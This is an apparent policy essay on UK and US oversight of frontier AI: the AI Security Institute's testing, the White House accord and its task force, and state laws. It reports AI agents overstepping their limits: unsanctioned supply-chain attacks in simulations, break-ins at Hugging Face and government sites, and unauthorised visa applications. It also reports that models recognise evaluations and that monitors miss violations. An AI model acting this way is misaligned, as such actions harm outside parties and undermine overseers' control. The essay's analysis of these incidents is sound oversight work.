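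Amodei's best reply is that he wants a law that would take the final decision away from companies like his, which largely concedes the objection. He also opposes using such a law to shield them from liability or to block most stricter state rules. Until a law passes, Anthropic's management can end the 14-day wait or the pause in releases whenever it likes. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day he announced these measures, so investors evidently did not expect them to cost the company much. The measures are therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if safety required a real sacrifice.

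## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models for the British government, usually before their developers release them. Unlike METR and Apollo, it is part of the state, but it too can examine a model only if the developer agrees.

### From safety to security

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, during the Bletchley Park summit. It was the first body of its kind, and other governments have since set up similar ones. Companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", Sunak said in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

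In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and on crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also began a partnership with the defence ministry's research laboratory. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* interprets this as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security.

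The institute has continued to test for the risk that AI systems escape human control, although its new name seemed to leave this out. Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them.

Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026, soon after he became prime minister, and moved the AI Security Institute to a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The institute's website is out of date and still describes it as part of the old department. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, oversees the institute and has a seat at the cabinet table.

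The move brought the testers closer to the prime minister. But a future prime minister could shrink or close the institute in the same way, by reorganizing departments. The campaign group ControlAI said in 2025 that the government had promised to make the institute a statutory body, which would give it its own legal basis. Parliament has also found the institute hard to supervise. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its July request to meet the institute had not been confirmed after almost two months.

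### Budget and staff

In 2025 the institute reported funding of £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom held senior posts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The government promised the institute an additional £120 million on 24 October 2026, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is about $161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, or almost exactly what Coefficient Giving granted to Resolution. The Treasury gave the sum without saying how many years it covers, although it expressed other spending in the same package as an amount per year. The period makes a large difference. Over three years, the new money would add

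£120 million ÷ 3 = £40 million a year,

which would raise a £66 million budget by about 60%. If the institute had to spend it all in one year, its budget would nearly triple.

The headline figures for the October budget cover more than the institute. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms together, of which the institute's £120 million is about a sixth. Another £165 million goes to biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory credits for using their models, worth up to £200 million at the companies' own prices, or twice the government's contribution.

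Some of the institute's own work also has little to do with extinction. It has studied how AI models persuade people about politics and how many people in Britain use chatbots for emotional support. A strict count of its spending on extreme risk would include its tests for loss of control and biological weapons, its alignment research and probably much of its cyber work, but the institute doesn't publish this breakdown.

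### How the institute tests a model

The institute's testing starts with a voluntary agreement with the developer. By February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let it test models before release. Google DeepMind has signed a voluntary memorandum on joint research.

The developer may switch off some of a model's safeguards for the tests. A public chatbot might refuse to help with a cyberattack because a separate filter blocks the request, and testers who saw only the refusal would not learn what the model could do if someone got past the filter. Other tests measure how hard it is to bypass the filter.

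To test the model's abilities in chemistry and biology, the institute's staff ask it to write laboratory protocols and compare its work with that of experts with PhDs. Tests of autonomy include simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers. They also cover more basic skills a model would need before it could do anything dangerous on its own. The institute runs many of its tests on Inspect, software it wrote and gives away, so companies and academics can run standardized tests of their own.

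For cyber tests, staff build a "range", a simulated computer network for the model to attack. Most ranges contain a weakness that the designers planted, but the institute's newest, Zero Energy, does not. Its designers modelled likely threats and reviewed the network's security, as a careful business would, and left the model to find its own way in. The institute reported on 1 December, alongside *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that both OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the result measures their ability rather than what a customer could get them to do.

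The institute tells the developer what it has found, ideally in time for the developer to fix it. In one case, it found several serious weaknesses that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch. The institute also publishes some results and, as The Star reports, works with Britain's national security agencies on emerging threats.

The institute also increasingly advises on how others should test. In October it published guidance on gaps in how companies evaluate frontier models during training (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). It plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

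### An AI model that attacked without permission

Besides the agents that broke into Hugging Face, other AI agents attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites incident reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself, as well as a news report about Meta. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, the institute tested whether it would behave the same way.

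Running the experiment on the internet would have risked another incident, so the institute used a tool called Petri, in which other AI models simulate the entire environment, including computers, websites and people. GPT-6 Astra received a cybersecurity task and could type commands in this environment. The testers had turned off the filters that normally block such attacks.

GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). A supply-chain attack corrupts software that other programs rely on, and so reaches everyone who uses those programs. For instance, the model created fake identities and used them to slip malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It made unsanctioned attacks more often than the earlier OpenAI models GPT-5.6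 Sol and GPT-5.5.

The 29.2% figure does not predict how often the model would do this in real use, because the institute built its scenarios to resemble the earlier incidents and the missing filters might have stopped many of the attacks. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may also behave worse than it would with real systems, or better because it thinks it is being tested. Still, nobody had asked for these attacks, and the real incidents show that such behaviour also occurs outside simulations. The comparison with older models is more reliable than the percentage, and it does not suggest that newer models will stay within their instructions without further work.

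### How fast abilities are growing

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from many models to show how abilities change over time. Its first edition, from December 2025, reported success rates on the simplified self-replication tasks of about 5% for models from 2023 and about 60% for the best models two years later. These tasks leave out much of what would make escape difficult in practice, such as a company's security staff trying to stop it.

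For cyber tasks, the institute measures difficulty by how long a human expert would need. It found that the length of task that AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still. To compare the two rates, one can work out the growth over a year:

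2^(12 ÷ 8) = 2.8 times, with a doubling time of eight months;

2^(12 ÷ 5) = 5.3 times, with a doubling time of five months.

If a model can complete a task that takes an expert one hour, its successor a year later could complete a task of nearly three hours at the first rate and more than five hours at the second.

Safeguards have improved too. Institute staff found a general way around the protections against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The first took about ten minutes and the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

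Such safeguards do little for open-weight models, because users can remove them. In a separate study, the institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Once a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, governments therefore have perhaps half a year to prepare before an open model has it too.

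### Paying for alignment research

The institute also makes grants. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, and the fund had grown to more than £27 million by February 2026. That month the project announced its first 60 grants, to projects in eight countries. Researchers can apply for up to £1 million each, and some also receive computing power. The project looks for people in fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science who might not otherwise work on AI.

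The project's backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI's $7.5 million is about a fifth of the total. The institute thus accepts research money from companies whose models it tests. The grants fund outside researchers, not the testers' salaries, so the conflict of interest is milder than if the companies paid for the tests. But the institute would still have another reason to avoid disputes with them.

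Britain has a second programme, Safeguarded AI, for which the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million. ARIA is a government funder of ambitious research, separate from the institute. The programme's researchers try to prove in advance that a system's actions will be safe in a particular setting, whereas the institute tests how models behave.

To run an electricity grid this way, for example, engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid and specify what must not happen, such as a blackout. An AI system then proposes how to run the grid and supplies a proof that, according to the model, the chance of a blackout stays below an agreed limit. A simpler program, the "gatekeeper", checks the proof. If the proof fails, the gatekeeper rejects the plan and an ordinary control system takes over.

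The approach doesn't require anyone to trust or understand the AI system, because the proof has to pass whatever the system's intentions are. But it does require an accurate mathematical model of what the system might affect. Engineers can model a grid fairly well, while nobody has a comparable model of everything an AI assistant with internet access might affect. The approach is therefore more promising for controlling machinery than for containing a general-purpose agent.

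### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November, the institute's director and its director of research wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham to warn him that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development" (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham asked the institute to publish the four-page letter the next day.

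ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German commentary, summarizes the evidence. OpenAI reports that for each day a researcher works, AI agents under that person's direction do almost six eight-hour days of work, up from half a day early in the year. The agents complete nearly half of their research tasks of several hours without human help. Anthropic reports that AI leads 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The letter also draws on METR's estimate that models are improving about twice as fast as before.

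These figures measure different things. Agent work per OpenAI researcher rose nearly twelvefold in under a year, but research did not become twelve times faster, because much of that work may be of little value and experiments still need computing power. METR's estimate of a doubling is a better guide to the effect on progress, although it covers only Anthropic. All three figures depend on the companies' own data, and the Institute has no independent way to measure what may be the most important trend it follows.

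The AI Security Institute defines recursive self-improvement as beginning only when AI systems do all the work of developing their successors. The institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. In the letter, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

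Their second concern was that methods of control are not keeping up. They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". Some of the figures that ai-monitor reports from the letter support this:

- About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. Automated monitoring flagged about 100,000 records of their work, and people reviewed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.
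- GPT-6.2 Astra recognized that it was in a test in 85% of the institute's runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them.
- When GPT-6.2 Astra monitored another model, it missed 19% of known rule violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning.

The last result is the most troubling, since developers often look for warning signs in a model's written reasoning. Perhaps the reasons made the violations look justified. The 85% figure makes reassuring results from the institute's own tests harder to trust.

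De Zoete and Burnikell, quoted in *Burnham* (Self, 2026), believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only "once it is already under way". Together, the two statements present Burnham with an acute form of the evidence dilemma.

On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety through the G20. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but did not require them to accept it.

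### Access without authority

The institute tests models by invitation, so companies can withdraw access at any time. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The leader of the Liberal Democrats raised the report with Burnham in Parliament. Anthropic already had an agreement with the institute and is among the companies most willing to allow outside inspection, so a less willing company could presumably refuse more easily.

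Voluntary access has advantages. A company may show more to testers who cannot fine it, and it benefits from the expertise of testers who can consult the security services. The institute was testing models within months of its launch because it did not have to wait for an act of Parliament. A developer fixed the biological weaknesses before release, which is good evidence that the arrangement can reduce risk. But fixing them also suited the developer, which would not want its product to help a terrorist. Nobody knows whether a company would accept a finding that it should not release a profitable model.

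Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, compared the institute's era with that of Britain's first factory inspectors. He said Parliament's laws to protect child workers achieved little until the government appointed four inspectors in 1833 to enforce them. The comparison is good, but it exposes a weakness in his own policy, because the AI Security Institute's capable inspectors have no law to enforce.

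A power to block releases would solve only part of the problem. A British order could keep a model from customers in Britain, but the leading developers are mostly American and could still train and use it in California. According to ai-monitor, the letter also describes how companies use their strongest models internally for months before any government tester sees them. By then a model may already have helped to build its successor. A legal right to see models early, and to obtain the data behind claims about automated research, would probably help the institute more than a power to block releases. That right would also need to be backed by a penalty that mattered to a foreign company, such as losing access to British customers.

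ControlAI proposes going further, with a regulator that would license frontier developers before, during and after development, and prohibit abilities such as unauthorized replication and autonomous self-improvement. It would cover developers whose models exceed set levels of computing power and general ability. The regulator could stop a model, at least within Britain, but it would have to judge dangerous abilities using tests that models increasingly recognize as tests.

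As of early December 2026, Britain has no law specific to frontier models. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a Commons committee asked ministers in a published letter whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements.

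Burnham's announcements of 30 November did not include a frontier AI bill. The only bill mentioned, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would tighten security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres, and require organizations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These rules could limit the damage from an AI-assisted attack, but as the government describes them, they would not require developers to submit models for testing. Narayan promised in October that ministers "will legislate wherever necessary", but gave no date.

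## The US federal response: the White House accord and its task force

The United States is better placed than Britain to stop a dangerous model, because most of the leading developers are American. So far its government has not sought a general power to do so. President Donald Trump is relying on a one-page agreement that leaders of six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, and on a task force that has until February to work out what else the government should do.

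### Events before the accord

Trump had settled on cooperation by early June, when he signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* attributes America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but also acknowledges that advanced AI raises new national security problems. The order makes it US policy to work "collaboratively with the private sector" on securing computer systems (Federal Register, 2026).

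The order encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure companies 30 days with an advanced model before release. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Thirty days may be enough to look for the security flaws that a new model could exploit, but it is too short for a study like METR's at Anthropic, which took eleven weeks.

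Over the following months, several companies disclosed that their models had gone beyond their closed test environments. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by September Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident. Nextgov, which covers federal technology, reported that OpenAI agents had also accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack the Education Department's website.

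These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they happened at companies with some of the largest safety teams in the industry. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began (recounted in Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the report is accurate, part of OpenAI's problem was that the people who saw the danger could not make anyone act.

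The government's first response was a voluntary framework that came out of a White House meeting with leading AI companies in early August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration did not publish the framework and that smaller developers complained. Without the text, companies that had not attended the meeting could hardly follow the rules, and outsiders could not tell whether the companies that had attended were following them.

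### What the companies promised

Trump posted the 29 September accord on his social network, Truth Social, as a page of text and a page of signatures. Its full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and the text is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). In it, companies that train and deploy frontier models promise four layers of checks.

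| Layer | Who does the work | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's own controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways |
| 2 | An internal team | Checks that the controls and monitoring work, and that someone fixes any problems |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Makes its own assessment of whether the controls work |
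| 4 | An independent committee of the company's board | Receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems get fixed |

Suppose that a model under test gets onto the internet. The first layer should raise an alarm. The internal team might then discover that nobody read the alarm over a weekend, and arrange for someone to be on duty. An outside evaluator would test whether the new arrangement works, and the board committee would hear about all of it. This is a sensible way to run a company, and large businesses already check their accounts in much the same way, but the evaluator is the only outsider who would have to be told about the incident.

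Six executives signed alongside Trump: Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others use. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both develop AI models and rent out the computing power that runs other companies' models.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into laws or regulations, and committed to follow them in the meantime.

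The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the agreement is not legally binding and names no auditors. None of the four layers requires a company to stop training a model, or to delay its release, while it fixes a problem. In this respect the accord is weaker than the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which at least describe conditions under which the company would hold a model back.

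Trump signed another executive order on the same day. It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in official documents and communications, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). He also asked Congress to put the new term into law. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents this as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence".

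The new name doesn't change any company's duties, but it could cause confusion. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond today's, but federal documents now use the term for ordinary chatbots too. Officials who later want to write a rule for superintelligence in the researchers' sense will need a different term.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

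Three other officials lead the task force with Clayton. Emil Michael is an undersecretary at the Pentagon. In 2025, Andrew Ferguson became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and Scott Kupor became head of the government's personnel office. Intelligence and defence officials are well placed to judge cyberattacks and foreign spying, but have less obvious expertise in judging whether a training method gives a model goals its developers did not intend.

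The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that this began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, which ends on 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts. The report will cover three subjects:

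- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends;
- "model control and accountability".

The third subject is the most closely related to loss of control. The advisers could examine whether companies can still direct and shut down their most capable systems. They could also write a narrower report on who is responsible when an agent misbehaves, which would be useful but would have little bearing on extreme risk.

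Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord. Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders told AI companies that late notification, inadequate fixes and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

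They did not explain what they would do about it. According to the White House account that Stan cites, participants in the October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Without a legal duty to report, a company must decide for itself whether an incident is serious enough to mention, and it has the most reason to stay quiet about the worst ones. A voluntary system can still collect reports of many small incidents, which other companies could learn from, but if a month passes without reports, the government cannot safely conclude that nothing went wrong.

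### Who would check the auditors

The accord depends heavily on its third layer, because outside evaluators are the only people involved who do not work for the company or sit on its board. But the company chooses the evaluator, and the accord does not specify what an evaluator must know, what it must examine or how independent it must be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a "giant loophole". Her firm, Schellman, sells AI assessments, so stricter rules would probably bring it business.

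Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an opinion piece by another auditor, similarly argues that if anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, a firm that does a careful and expensive job will lose clients to one that asks few questions. This auditor also has an interest in making the argument, but it is sound. The United States learned a similar lesson from the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditors had approved misleading accounts, and in 2002 Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies.

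An industry self-regulatory body could supply such rules without a new federal inspectorate. American stockbrokers already have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel them. Clayton knows the arrangement well because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA. The regular meetings that the accord's signatories have promised could develop into a similar body for AI.

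A self-regulatory body could carry out a law on frontier models, but it would be a poor substitute for one. FINRA's penalties matter because federal law requires most brokers to belong to it, so a firm it expels loses its business. If an AI body without a law behind it expelled a developer, the developer could keep training models. The largest companies would also strongly influence the rules and might write them to suit themselves.

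### The government's own testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, is the nearest American equivalent of the UK AI Security Institute. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. CAISI tests models, including foreign ones, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and develops methods that others can use for such tests.

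Like the British institute, CAISI relies on companies' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, counts these partnerships among the building blocks of a future federal system. CAISI cannot block a release, and a company can satisfy the third layer of the accord without working with it.

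CAISI began with very little money. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends at least $84 million a year, and wants CAISI to be able to advise senior officials and AI companies directly. At October's exchange rate, the £66 million that the British institute reported for 2025 comes to

£66 million × 1.34 = about $88 million,

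so even eight times the original sum would give CAISI slightly less than its British counterpart.

OpenAI's blueprint contains a good argument for spending the money. The federal government has a combination of classified intelligence, experts in chemical, biological and nuclear defence, and secure computers that no private company can reproduce. A commercial auditor can check whether a filter blocks the questions it was designed to block, but judging whether those are the right ones to block requires someone who knows how real weapons programmes fail.

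The government also pays for research. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military research, to lead a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF). AI Forge, a joint programme of DARPA and the NSF, appears to follow from that recommendation. Of the federal measures, it most resembles the work of Resolution or Britain's Alignment Project, and it is the only one that might make advanced systems safer rather than just detect unsafe ones.

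### The cryptography findings

The clearest test of cooperation so far came in December. On the 5th, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Encryption keeps messages and payments secret by relying on mathematical problems too hard to solve in a reasonable time.

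The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public and say the findings do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, sooner than they had planned.

Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change. The United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The government therefore had time to warn the operators who most needed it before criminals or foreign states learned of the discovery, although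 no law on frontier models required the companies to act as they did.

The NSA also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarized in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They may have agreed to more in private.

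A pause might have been a mistake. Shafi Goldwasser, the cryptographer who co-founded RESI, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her view, since a third could soon do the same. That third company might not have signed any agreement or want to contact the NSA.

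The episode was a favourable case for cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on secure encryption themselves, and they gave up little by telling the government. A request to withhold a profitable model would be a much harder test. On the one occasion when the government reportedly asked for restraint instead of information, it had to accept whatever restraint the companies were willing to offer.

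### Whether a moral promise is enough

Trump calls the accord "morally binding" and thinks AI companies should police themselves. Vance also prefers working with the companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

There is a reasonable case for making the accord voluntary. Nobody yet knows how best to audit a frontier model, so if Congress wrote today's imperfect tests into law, they might be obsolete within a year. Companies may also be more open when testing is voluntary, as in Britain, and work can start sooner. Anthropic gave METR desks 16 days after the signing, and OpenAI announced embedded assessments within seven weeks.

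The accord deserves only part of the credit for those inspections, because Amodei and Sam Altman had promised employee-like access earlier in September. OpenAI's pilots fall well short of what Altman promised, and they also show the weakness of the arrangement. OpenAI says they fulfill the accord, but the accord assigns nobody outside the company to decide whether they do.

Newsweek objected that AI cannot conceive of morality and that morality is perhaps the last word one would associate with American boardrooms, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). The first objection misses the point, because the accord makes demands of executives, not their models. The second is unfair to some executives but raises a valid concern. A moral promise works mainly through shame, which requires other people to find out when the promise is broken, but under the accord, reports on a company's failures go to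 a committee of its own board.

The four layers also closely resemble what the leading companies already had. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had internal monitoring, outside testers and a board safety committee. If its executives did dismiss warnings, a better internal structure would not have been enough. Someone with authority outside the company would have had to receive the warnings, or the employees who gave them would have needed protection to take them elsewhere.

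Existing law gives the government some power over the signatories. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might pursue one that advertised an audit that never took place. It would find it harder to act against a company whose audit took place but was weak.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that the government can also put heavy pressure on an AI company. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to TNW's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills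 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

Amodei signed the accord four days after the appeals court ruled. Under its first layer, he is supposed to keep close control of his company's models, while the judges in the majority had accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Both positions can make sense, since an army may not want a supplier that can change its tools during a war. But Anthropic must now decide how much to disclose through a reporting system that a senior Pentagon official is building. A company that has been punished for its views on safety has less reason to trust such a system and volunteer bad news.

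Those involved disagree about what the accord will lead to. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord is worth having as a first step because it gives boards and journalists a public list of promises to ask about. But if it were the final settlement, the company that built a dangerous model would still decide whether to stop it.

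### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft Great American AI Act. OpenAI published its blueprint the same week. The blueprint includes a "reverse federalism", in which Congress would build national rules from recent and pending state laws (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP*). One of the main obstacles to agreement is how far a federal law should override those state laws.

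In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would go much further than the accord. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers of the most advanced systems would face fines of at least $1 million a day if they deployed them without taking part. That would give the government a means of stopping a release, but not of stopping a company from training a model and using it internally.

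IFP recommends a more modest law that would require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and disclose how they manage the risks of automating AI research. Such a law could not stop a model either, but it would directly address companies that keep quiet about incidents and executives who ignore their own staff, the two failures that the accord does not address.

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. The task force's 120 days end almost six weeks later, so its conclusions will go to a new Congress, which will have to start again on any legislation.

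## State laws in California and New York, and the campaign money around them

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models while Congress has been debating. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will follow on 1 January 2027. Both turn AI companies' voluntary promises into legal duties, but neither lets a state official stop a model. AI regulation also became an issue in the November 2026 elections, and political committees focused on AI spent more than $72 million on them.

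### How New York came to copy California

On 29 September 2025 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed SB 53, state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stricter first bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators had given up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

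New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill that June. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a version that used much of California's text but kept several of his provisions (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026)). Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. The maximum fines are now a tenth of those the legislature approved.

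### Which developers and which risks

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define the developers they cover in almost identical terms. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Businesses that only use other companies' models or build products on them have no duties under either law.

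New York also copied California's threshold for catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Under both laws, the harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
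- evades the control of its developer or user.

These cases include misuse and a sudden loss of control. They leave out a gradual loss of control, which involves no single incident, and most ways a small group might use AI to take power. Both laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

### What the companies must do

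Both laws require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, so a company that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. This is the laws' most important change to the voluntary system. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

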